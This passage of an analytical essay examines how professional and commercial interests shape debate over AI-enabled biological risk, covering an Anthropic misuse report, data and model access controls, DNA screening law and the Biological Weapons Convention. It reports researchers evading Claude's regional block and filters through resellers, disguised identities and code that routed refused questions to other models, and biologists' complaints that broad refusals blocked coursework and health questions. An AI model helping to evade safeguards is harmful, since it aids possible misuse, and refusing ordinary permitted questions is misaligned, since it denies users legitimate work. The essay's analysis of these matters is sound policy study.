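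Expertise would produce much the same pattern. A virologist who reads the chikungunya proposal recognises the kind of experiment and knows how much of it could go wrong. Weber spent years in a job where missing a weapons programme was the worst possible error. Gounder, as a physician, has reason to think about drug supplies and public trust. Each concentrated on the part of the problem they knew best, and would probably have done so even with no career at stake.

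Individual virologists' comments are more informative than the tally. Andersen defended the research in one remark and scientists' authority over it in the other, and both positions suit a virologist's interests. Eloit first said that AI had added nothing here, a comfortable view for his profession, but then conceded a wider risk of misuse, which could justify restrictions on his field. That concession makes his testimony more credible than Andersen's, though Eloit is retired and has less to lose.

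Wain-Hobson also has a stake in the debate, because he campaigns against gain-of-function research. In his first essay on the report, he wrote that the only reason to do the chikungunya work today is "to threaten or do harm". Anthropic, which had seen the application, thought similar research could lead to better vaccines and treatments. Wain-Hobson's view of uplift, however, is close to Eloit's. He thinks AI tools merely draw on a vast published literature, and therefore wants publishers to tag the ferret papers so that Claude can exclude them. He attacks the field that other virologists defend, so his agreement that the AI added little makes it less likely that this opinion is only a defence of the field.

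His best argument is to ask why honest researchers would hide. He complains that none of the specialists interviewed had mentioned the concealment, but at least one had. Koblentz told Gounder that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that scientists might also just want the most powerful tools for their research and careers. The second explanation fits the fake identities and disguised locations well, because nobody in a blocked country can use Claude without them, whatever the purpose. But the block does not explain why the toxin researcher wanted vague progress reports, or why later papers from the chikungunya project described the altered virus as having lost functions rather than gained them. Those two details are more suspicious than the disguised connections, although scientists also keep unpublished work vague to stop rivals from copying it.

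### What Anthropic stood to gain or lose

Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded AI company, and a report in which it catches suspicious researchers supports that reputation. Outsiders cannot check its account, and The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that the company keeps saying things "that cannot be verified". Anthropic has a decent reason for the secrecy, since the researchers may have done nothing wrong and could come to harm if it named them. But the judgments most flattering to the company, such as how little the bird-flu researcher gained, therefore rest on Anthropic's interpretation of its own records.

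Anthropic has reasons both to want regulation and to fear it, as does any AI company that warns about its own models. Amodei has argued that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, but government intervention can hurt the company that asks for it. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, went offline after the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux that month, an anonymous biologist blamed this partly on Anthropic's own talk of danger and feared that its warnings about biology would bring similar trouble to that field.

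Anthropic also has an interest in action against foreign competitors. In another chapter of the report, it accuses seven Chinese AI laboratories of covert campaigns to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers on a large scale, and says that a copied model does not inherit Claude's safeguards. If governments accept that foreign laboratories use Claude for dangerous biology, they have one more reason to act against the resellers that also help competitors copy it. Anthropic's complaint that the chikungunya platform fell back on a more permissive model also makes its own caution look better, although, as Gounder noted, Anthropic did not reveal which model that was or whether the model answered. The regional block costs Anthropic money, because the resellers' trade shows that scientists in those countries would pay for Claude.

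Anthropic also wants to sell Claude to biologists, so it gains when people believe that Claude is good at biology, and a warning about misuse encourages that belief as much as a discovery does. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes how Benchling, which makes software for biologists, was using Claude to speed up research, and then immediately sets out the company's concern about misuse. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, and acknowledged the danger of such abilities in the same announcement. In September its own biology laboratory announced that AI agents had discovered an enzyme system that might be useful for editing genes. Some outside experts called the result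 early and incremental, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, and a biologist who had recently finished his doctorate in Copenhagen told CNN that his unpublished work described essentially the same thing.

These interests do not all favour alarm, so they cannot explain the whole report, but they help in deciding which parts to trust. Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that the banned operator returned within days, that its filters barely affected the toxin work, or that Claude had written much of the code that sent refused questions to other models, so those admissions are probably true. But Anthropic would benefit from the report's main recommendation. It concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, whose identity and institution the company has checked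 and whose data it keeps for a time. Such programmes would let it keep selling to scientists, reassure governments and shut out the resellers. The recommendation may still be right, but it needs better support than five cases that Anthropic selected and only Anthropic can examine.

### Biologists as Anthropic's customers

Life scientists also have a stake in the debate as users of AI, and for many of them that stake is more immediate than any rule about dangerous pathogens. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it added safeguards that restrict a wide range of questions about dual-use biology. It said tests had shown that its 2025 models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer be sure of this for newer models.

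The biologist whose essay Cremieux published complains that the restrictions reached much further than dangerous research. The biologist argues that if every new model had the safeguards Fable 5 launched with, they would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and someone with a known interest in biology might get no answers at all. The biologist also accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence that it understands biology, and worries that the resulting regulation would slow the search for new treatments. Because the essay is anonymous, readers cannot check the author's stake. Anthropic's description of the restrictions confirms that they were broad, but not how often they stopped a student or a patient.

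People who lose access to a useful tool have reason to call its danger exaggerated, and a frustrated biologist sees each refusal of a harmless question as proof of the exaggeration. This stake is easy to overlook because biologists share it with AI companies that want fewer restrictions. It also differs from the stake in grants and publications. A virologist who wants to deflect suspicion from the laboratory might welcome strict limits on chatbots in general but object when they apply to the one the laboratory uses.

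The September report cannot show whether the benefits of Fable 5's safeguards outweighed their drawbacks, because all five biology cases involved versions of Claude that were weaker or less restricted than Fable 5. The cases show that such users exist, but not whether the stricter filter would have stopped them or how many ordinary scientists it would also have stopped.

Anthropic's answer to both problems is an access programme that would let biologists who prove their identity ask questions the company would refuse from strangers. Weber wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers, and Wain-Hobson wants companies to ban anyone who will not identify themselves openly, as virologists do when they sign their papers. A biologist at a well-known university would give up some privacy in return for a better tool. An independent researcher or a student at a small college may find it harder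 to qualify.

Identity checks would probably have excluded the disguised accounts in all five cases, but they would not have shown what the research was for. The bird-flu researcher appeared to be affiliated with a credible institution, and the pox proposal described a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. Both might have qualified as trusted users if they had been in a country that Anthropic serves. Someone at the company would then have to decide which institutions and purposes are acceptable, which is the power Andersen objected to. Inglesby's proposal for government review of models would move some of these decisions from the company to the government. Scientists in the blocked countries would remain shut out under either arrangement, whatever they were working on, and would still have the same reason to buy access from a reseller.

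## Whether to control biological data, AI models or DNA orders

Anthropic's access programme would put the check at the chatbot. Governments could also act earlier, by restricting the data that biological AI models learn from, or later, by screening orders for the DNA needed to turn a design into an organism. Limits on data fall mainly on scientists who measure what viruses can do, limits on models fall on the people who build them, and screening falls on companies that make DNA. If professional stakes decided opinions, each group would recommend a control that falls on another group.

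### Restricting data about viruses

In February 2026, twelve researchers proposed sorting biological datasets into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). A dataset's level would depend on how much it could help a model acquire a dangerous ability, such as predicting which variants of a pandemic virus would spread more easily. Higher levels would have stricter access rules. Most biological data would stay open, with restrictions on only a narrow set, chiefly datasets that link a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility or escape from immunity. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), notes that the name alludes to laboratory biosafety levels but that the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

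Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a co-author, explained the reasoning in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. She is less concerned about ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude than about models that learn from DNA much as chatbots learn from text. Such a model's abilities depend on its training data, so some developers have left out data on viruses. The builders of Evo, a well-known DNA model, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. This precaution is weak if the data remain on the open web, because other people can add them to the model later. Pannu would give legitimate researchers access but end anonymous downloads. She also says developers have to guess what to exclude because there is no expert-backed guidance.

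Her argument depends on somebody being able to tell which data matter. Pannu told Axios that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, and she concludes that it is worth preparing for the worst case. But those failures are also a reason to doubt that a committee would sort datasets into the right levels. It might restrict data that turn out to be harmless, or leave open data from which a later model learns something dangerous. The authors want governments to reassess the restrictions regularly. That would free data that were restricted needlessly, but it would not fix the opposite mistake, because nobody can recall data from the open web.

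According to the abstract in *Science*, 100 researchers endorsed a general appeal to prevent misuse of such AI systems. The appeal followed a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, the 1975 meeting at which biologists agreed on limits for early genetic engineering. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework itself. Support for the general appeal shows that many scientists are concerned about misuse, but not that they agree on the framework's five tiers.

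Supporters of open science object that sharing data lets other laboratories check and build on results, and that small laboratories depend on this most. In an outbreak, scientists everywhere would need measurements of the new virus within days, but a data framework would class some of those measurements as the most sensitive. Any such framework would need an emergency exception that takes effect faster than a committee normally decides.

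Jaime Yassif, a former vice-president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, accepts part of the objection. She supports managed access to new data but thinks that trying to remove infectious-disease information already online would probably fail and could harm useful research. Most of the data that future models will need do not exist yet, so she believes there is still time to act. Her approach would also shift the burden to scientists who have yet to publish, since those whose datasets are already public would keep the credit and face no new restrictions.

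Several of the framework's authors do work that it would not hinder. Doni Bloomfield is a law professor, and Pannu and Tom Inglesby study health security, a field whose advice governments would need to classify the data. But Michael Imperiale, another of the twelve authors, is a virologist, and Nadav Brandes develops AI models for genetics. Their support is harder to explain by professional self-interest, although the framework may restrict too little data to hinder either of them much.

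### Limiting access to biological AI models

Protein designers came under pressure earlier. In 2023 Amodei took his warning about unskilled attackers to Congress. In 2024 more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins signed voluntary commitments, which OODA Loop's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort to Prevent A.I. Bioweapons* described at the time. Their promises included buying DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. They remained free to publish their models, and nobody can penalise a signatory who breaks a promise.

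A limit on releasing models would burden protein designers far more than having to choose a careful DNA supplier. An academic group that publishes a model openly gets users, citations and free corrections. If it restricts access, it has to run a service and vet applicants for years, probably continuing after the grant that paid for the model has ended, and a promotion committee may give its members little credit for this work.

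NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes that developers assess how dangerous a tool is and, where the risk justifies it, decide what makes a user legitimate and verify applicants. NTI argues that managed access also makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool after they get it. This work would be harder for academic developers than for companies with paying customers, which already have accounts, servers and staff to check identities. Strict rules could therefore leave universities dependent on tools that companies control, so academic developers would have a reason to resist them even if they thought the risk was real.

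Bloomfield and colleagues complain that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments, according to Axios. Developers' interest in open release could explain this, but so could the lack of guidance that Pannu describes, because a laboratory cannot easily run a test that nobody has agreed on. Evo's builders acted against their own interest when they left viruses out of its training data, since including them would have made the model more useful to people who make vaccines.

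### The June 2026 letter on DNA screening

The third proposal has the most famous supporters. On 3 June 2026 two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), released an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026), urging Congress to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. Signatories include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. The duty would fall on companies that sell synthetic DNA and on manufacturers of the machines that make it. Suppliers would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got past screening. The letter does not call for rules on AI developers.

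NSCEB (2026), the newsletter of a national commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories in the week of publication, and more than 50 people have since added their names. The signatories disagree about AI. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, signed alongside the heads of the companies he criticises. Drew Endy and Andrew Weber, who reacted very differently to Anthropic's report three months later, also both signed. People with such different views could sign because the text describes the evidence about present-day risk as "genuinely mixed" and says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". In *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), FAI's Josh Wentzel called the measure "noncontroversial". A signature is therefore weak evidence of what the signatory thinks about AI-bio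 risk.

### The screening bill and the White House policy

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to this effect on 29 January 2026, and the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) went to the Commerce Committee. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write regulations for everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States. Sellers would have to:

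- screen orders against a government list of sequences of concern
- verify the identity and legitimacy of customers
- submit to audits and to test orders at random intervals
- contribute to a system for spotting suspicious orders spread across several companies

Under the bill, a company that broke the screening rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and an individual up to $500,000. Sellers could offer a quicker review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. The bill places no duties on AI developers.

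The White House has meanwhile acted on its own, issuing a DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026 under the same executive order as the July research policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening tools verified by the government's standards institute, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

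The bill and the policy use the same control point, but the bill would mainly penalize sellers. Under the policy, a scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy does not penalize companies that buy DNA with private money. A virologist with a federal grant therefore has a selfish reason to want the bill passed, since it would bind everyone who sells DNA in the country, not only those who supply grantees.

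The Senate bill has not passed. It and a House counterpart, H.R. 10197, were still pending when NTI published its analysis on 12 November, and NTI was asking for a combined version early in the next Congress. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A milder bill has gone further, moving from the House to the Senate in July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). It supports voluntary standards, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* recommends it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

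CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) shows that California completed a state law on gene synthesis on 30 September, without waiting for Congress. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) analysed a May version that tied manufacturers of benchtop machines to the 2024 federal screening framework. The White House policy has now replaced that framework. If the final law still refers to the 2024 framework, manufacturers may have to follow two sets of rules, the kind of patchwork the letter's signatories hoped to avoid.

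### The technical case for checking orders

The case for screening DNA orders does not depend on who signed the letter. Someone who has no sample of a pathogen must obtain its genetic material before doing any harm with it, however good the design, and a DNA company sees the request at that point. The company can run the same check whether the customer got the idea from a published paper, a chatbot or a biological AI model. Screening is also useful whether AI adds a great deal to an attacker's abilities or almost nothing.

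Screening DNA orders causes little trouble for most customers. A university scientist who orders harmless DNA can usually expect a quick answer, whereas a rule on data or models would affect people long before anyone knew what they intended to make. Keeping records of orders also helps, because an attacker who expects investigators to trace an order may never place it.

The idea of screening DNA orders is also older than the AI companies that now promote it, so it did not originate as a way to deflect attention from their chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history with the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, which showed that someone could make a virus without a sample of it. Private firms had developed screening software for voluntary use by the mid-2000s, and the largest suppliers formed the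 International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009.

Screening has limits, however. It would probably not have prevented the anthrax letters of 2001, which Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes to a microbiologist from the Army's biodefense laboratory, because someone with access to a pathogen has no need to order its DNA. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that recent tests also found gaps in the voluntary checks at several US companies. A legal duty with audits should reduce such gaps, but screening will still not be enough on its own. The senators themselves call it a "stopgap" in their bill until the government has a broader strategy.

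### Does each group want to regulate someone else?

AI companies largely fit the claim, though OpenAI is a partial exception. Their leaders asked for a law that would cost their own firms almost nothing, and firms that have invested in biodefense companies may profit from greater concern about biological attack. But Gizmodo reported that, in the same week as the letter, OpenAI published a plan for federal vetting of AI models that was stricter than the one in a recent executive order by President Trump. Amodei has also argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. So support for DNA screening has not replaced support for rules on AI, at least at these two companies. Vetting would also burden smaller rivals more, so OpenAI's plan is not entirely against its own interest.

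Protein designers fit the self-interest explanation better. David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, signed the letter, as did Eric Nguyen, who helped to build Evo. Screening DNA orders leaves both free to release models. But they also know from experience that many designs fail when someone makes them, so expertise would explain their signatures equally well.

DNA companies seem to refute the claim, because they want Congress to regulate their own industry. Four people from Twist Bioscience and three from Ansa Biotechnologies were among the first signatories. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Ansa's chief executive, Jason Gammack, admits that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes forces a company to turn away revenue. He explains that a company that already screens would want a law because competitors that skip the checks "may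 win the order", and he asks for "a level playing field".

A law would make those competitors pay for screening, as Ansa already does. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports the Senate bill, says many leading US firms already meet the standards the bill would set. The companies' request therefore goes only partly against their own interest. They would still be accepting audits, test orders and large fines that no law imposes on them today. They also began screening with no assurance that their rivals would ever have to, which is better evidence that they take the danger seriously than what they have written to Congress.

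Companies with a head start can also try to shape the rules. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Melissa Hopkins (2026) counts industry support among the reasons screening has advanced politically, but she lists regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees, among the problems to solve. She recommends expanding the US industry that screens orders on behalf of DNA companies. At least one signatory, Kevin Flyangolts of Aclid, runs a firm that sells such screening. The law would create customers for his company, so his support is much less informative than Ansa's.

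Biologists who work on dangerous viruses are clearer exceptions. Alexander Bukreyev, who directs a viral pathogenesis laboratory in Texas, signed the letter. His DNA orders are the kind that would attract questions, and the quicker review for universities may not help much when the sequence is on the government's list. Critics of gain-of-function research, who oppose these biologists on most questions about virology, also signed. They include Richard Ebright and Bryce Nickels, co-founders of Biosafety Now, the group for which Wain-Hobson writes.

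The claim does not help explain the positions of people who work in biosecurity policy. Inglesby co-wrote the data framework, signed the letter on DNA and wants outside review of AI models, so he favours controls at all three points. He sells neither DNA nor AI, so nearly any control he recommended would fall on others. A policy specialist who sincerely wanted every sensible safeguard would recommend the same controls as one who wanted more authority for the field.

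For such specialists, a more revealing test is whether they will criticise the measure they are known for. Sentinel Bio is a non-profit that has made DNA screening one of its main programmes, and its two co-founders signed the letter. The day after the White House published its policy, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, celebrated the success but warned that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and that Sentinel might then give it lower priority. Sentinel had just hired someone to lead its screening programme, so it had little to gain by casting doubt on it. But the same post announces a second programme, on laboratory services and physical materials, and doubts about screening help justify it. The warning is still credible, because Sentinel could have argued for the new programme without casting doubt on the old one.

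## The Biological Weapons Convention and the scholars of past weapons programmes

A screening law binds the people who buy and sell DNA, but a government that wanted a biological weapon could make the DNA itself. The main legal restraint on governments is the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that entered into force in March 1975. Zanders (2025), in *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of biological weapons control*, counted 189 member states after Kiribati joined in May 2025.

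Officials who work on the Convention could gain new powers and money from alarm about AI. Scholars of past weapons programmes could lose standing, because their best-known finding is that biological weapons are very hard to make.

### A ban without inspectors

The Convention forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It relies on what specialists call the general purpose criterion rather than a list of banned microbes. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, explains the criterion in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A state may hold anything relevant to such weapons only for a permitted purpose, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The same bacterium can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The ban also covers undiscovered pathogens,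 so it already applies to anything an AI model might design.

A ban that depends on purpose is hard to check, and the Convention has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating a binding protocol on verification, but the talks stopped in 2001 when the United States refused to support the draft. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some experts on the treaty increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon. This conclusion goes against treaty specialists' professional interests, since an inspectorate would be the largest institution they could hope for in their field.

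The Convention has a small secretariat in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit. Member states enlarged it in 2022, though Secretary-General António Guterres described it only as "modestly reinforced" in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome Document for Biological Weapons Convention’s Ninth Review Conference*. The unit also depends on donors, and needed money from five governments and the European Union to bring 33 experts from developing countries to a meeting in August 2026.

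### The working group set up in 2022

At the same 2022 conference, member states created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven topics, including verification, transparency and scientific developments. Member states also asked it to design two permanent bodies, one to review science and technology and one to promote international cooperation and assistance. By the end of August 2026, the group had spent 55 working days on substantive work and had adopted none of its recommendations.

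The group works by consensus. Delegates approve the draft report paragraph by paragraph, but those approvals bind no one if the whole report fails. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. The rest includes some of the oldest disputes, such as whether a country may challenge another's refusal to export biological equipment to it. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting in December 2025.

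Even with full agreement, the draft would only create another group to discuss verification, after a review conference in 2027. The United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026) schedules the last session for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned delegates in August that without a deal the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether to take the subject to another forum, and suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons in war.

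### President Trump's verification pledge

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised treaty specialists, because the United States had resisted verification proposals since 2001. Trump presented the plan as a response to "reckless experiments overseas", which he blamed for the COVID-19 pandemic.

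The White House published no plan. In December the US delegation invited diplomats in Geneva to a lunchtime event, and its flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could contribute to "implementation, verification, and enforcement". Zanders attended and describes the event in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, proposed using AI to help governments complete their voluntary reports under the treaty, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and improve DNA screening. He did not mention verification until his last paragraph, and he did not connect it with AI. His delegation submitted no working paper on the subject.

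American negotiators have since been cautious. In February 2026 they proposed that future talks on verification cover only Articles I and II of the Convention, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Many delegations wanted a wider scope. In August the Americans questioned the words "legally-binding" in the draft. Either position could be part of a serious plan, but developing one would require staff. At the end of President Biden's term about 30 specialists worked on biosecurity in the White House. Under Trump there have been periods with nobody assigned to it full time, according to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026).

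Specialists disagreed about how to respond. Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that the technical objections are well founded and that no expert expects AI to fill the gap alone. He still advises diplomats to take advantage of the pledge, because high-level American attention is valuable "in any form". They could, for example, appeal to Trump's wish to export American AI by asking for tools that help poorer countries with their reports. The Convention, he writes, "cannot afford to be picky about its champions". Fluegel is openly arguing for using AI to attract political support to a weak institution, but he is promoting AI as a tool rather than exaggerating its danger.

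Zanders had a similar reason to welcome the pledge, since he has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years and would gain from a great power's renewed attention to them. Instead he dismissed the event in Geneva, comparing it to the gruel in *Oliver Twist*. His dismissal is more credible because it went against his own interest, although he also disliked the tone of the speech, which may have influenced his view.

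The idea has a more basic weakness that better software would not fix. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. AI could help them collect and compare information, but they would still have to decide what to disclose and who may ask questions about it.

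### What the treaty's institutions gain from AI

The Biological Weapons Convention binds governments, so it matters most if governments are the main danger, and one would expect its institutions to concentrate on state weapons programmes. Because they are underfunded, one would also expect them to present AI as a reason for new powers and new bodies. These two expectations are in tension, because much of the fear about AI concerns individuals and small groups, whom the Convention reaches only through its members' national laws.

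Good evidence supports the prediction about new bodies. The working group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August 2026 session by citing reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he warned of a gap between these capabilities and governments' ability to understand and govern them, and said that closing it was "precisely why our work here matters". Meyer had ten working days left and needed to give delegates a reason to hurry. During the same session, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the support unit held an event on how to design the scientific advisory body (UNIDIR 2026). In November, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026), by Khotcholava, one of the institute's writers, listed AI among the threats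 that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover.

But member states put the plan for an advisory body in the working group's mandate in 2022, and it did not come from alarm about AI. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) shows that Meyer modelled the body's reporting powers on those of the chemical weapons treaty's scientific board. Scientific advice is obviously useful to a convention on biology. AI has given the body's supporters a topical argument for something they already wanted, and that argument may well be correct.

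Delegates have also had to consider the advisers' own stakes. The experts would serve as individuals and declare any conflicts of interest. In August some delegates asked what would happen to an expert who failed to declare one, and whether the government that nominated the expert would share the blame. They left both questions open. Guthrie, who has made such declarations himself, thinks the threat to their reputation and future funding keeps experts honest. That is plausible for shares or consulting fees, but much less so for a scientist's loyalty to a field or a scholar's attachment to a theory, because no register would reveal these.

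The prediction about state programmes is harder to confirm because delegates spend most of their time on disputes between governments as part of their job. Specialists with no mandate over states are a more useful comparison. NTI convenes the AIxBio Global Forum, a network of experts on AI and biology, and promoted it at the working group's session that August (NTI, 2025). The forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) warns that AI could make it easier for "malicious actors" to build a biological weapon and could also make the worst possible weapon more dangerous. It does not mention state weapons programmes or the Convention. It asks governments, companies, universities and philanthropists to develop technical guardrails and other forms of governance. The signatories include employees of Anthropic, the DNA company Twist Bioscience and the grant-maker Sentinel Bio, all of which already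 work on such safeguards.

Each community therefore describes the attacker that its own tools could stop. But the same pattern would appear if the communities had divided the work between them, and "malicious actors" can include governments. That wording may also have made it easier for people from the United States, China, India and Nigeria to sign the same text.

There are independent reasons to worry about states, but people who regard them as the main danger can still doubt that a treaty between states will contain them. In March 2026 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also works on biodefense, held a workshop for officials, scientists and companies. Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarise the discussion in *Biosecurity 2026*. Participants thought that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea almost certainly had the capability to develop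 biological weapons, while almost no terrorist organisation wanted to use them. The summary also describes the Convention as the solution to a 20th-century problem, unable to deal with suspicions about its most powerful members, and recommends supplementing it with other forms of governance.

Others doubt that a new agreement would do any better. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) called proposals for an international accord on using AI to create biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

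### Why weapons programmes failed

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes at George Mason University, has one of the best-known explanations of why so few groups have used biological weapons if they are so dangerous. She disputes the common belief that any state or terrorist group with enough money and determination can make them. Her 2014 book, *Barriers to bioweapons*, draws on extensive interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists.

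Her argument starts from tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing a task, often beside an expert, and cannot fully write down. A group with the right papers, equipment and microbes may still fail because nobody in it has that skill. For the skill to spread, the group has to be organised so that people work together, admit failures and pass on what they learn.

The Soviet programme had far more money and staff than any terrorist group. But according to a reviewer of the book in an ISSF roundtable, rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy led people to concentrate on following "correct" procedures, and sometimes to fake results. The programme still produced weapons, at enormous cost. In an earlier article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in South Africa's smaller programme and in Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked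 the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a chemical weapon. The book also covers Iraq.

Secrecy is particularly damaging to weapons programmes because it keeps apart people who need each other's knowledge. The Convention's critics tend to miss that a ban makes these programmes less likely to succeed by forcing them into hiding, even if no inspector ever finds them.

The thesis also fits the treaty's mandate, because if such weapons require a large, stable organisation, governments are the most likely to build them. Scholars' and diplomats' views can therefore support each other without any coordination. Anthropic drew a different lesson from the same history, citing the Soviet programme to show that weapons work can look innocent. Both lessons can be true, since a programme can be well hidden and still work badly.

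### A reputation that AI might threaten

Ouagrham-Gormley does not think AI removes the barrier. According to George Mason University (2024), she thinks new tools create problems that require new forms of expertise to solve. That year she spoke at a think-tank event covered in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted governments to evaluate powerful biological AI models before release. Ouagrham-Gormley replied that before regulating such models, "we absolutely need to better understand the capability itself".

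The two proposals overlap, because evaluating a model is one way to understand what it can do. But while the evidence is incomplete, Cicero would have developers wait for an evaluation, whereas Ouagrham-Gormley would have regulators wait for better knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley's approach spares scientists unnecessary rules, but it leaves dangerous models unregulated if the technology improves before the tests are finished.

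A scholar known for showing that biological weapons are hard to make has an obvious intellectual interest in resisting the claim that a chatbot has made them easy to make. She does doubt AI's effect, as one would expect from that interest.

She published the article in 2012 and the book in 2014, years before ChatGPT, so she cannot have shaped her findings to play down chatbots. This is her strongest defence, but it does not show that the findings still apply, because no Soviet or Iraqi scientist could ask a machine why an experiment had failed. A scholar who reached an honest result about one period may go on assuming it holds in the next, and may be the last to notice if it does not.

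Her demand for tests counts in her favour, because a test could prove her wrong. Someone who only wanted to protect a theory would do better to argue only from history. Expertise also explains her position and her colleague Koblentz's caution about Anthropic's report, since people who have spent years studying failed weapons programmes will naturally ask where the next one would fail.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire a difficult skill outside any established programme. But it is a single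 case, chosen because he succeeded, and an explosive, unlike a pathogen, does not have to be kept alive.

Newer evidence complicates both positions. In a 2025 laboratory study, access to chatbots did not give novices the expected advantage, which seems to support Ouagrham-Gormley. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND then read the participants' conversations with the models. According to a summary of their analysis in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Better models could remove the obstacle of incorrect advice even if users' hands-on skills did not improve.

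AI is less likely to remove the organisational barriers. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments of AI underestimate how hard it is to join the stages of weapons development into a working system. Organisation was already central to Ouagrham-Gormley's 2012 article, so the thesis's defenders did not take up this point only when chatbots began to improve at laboratory advice.

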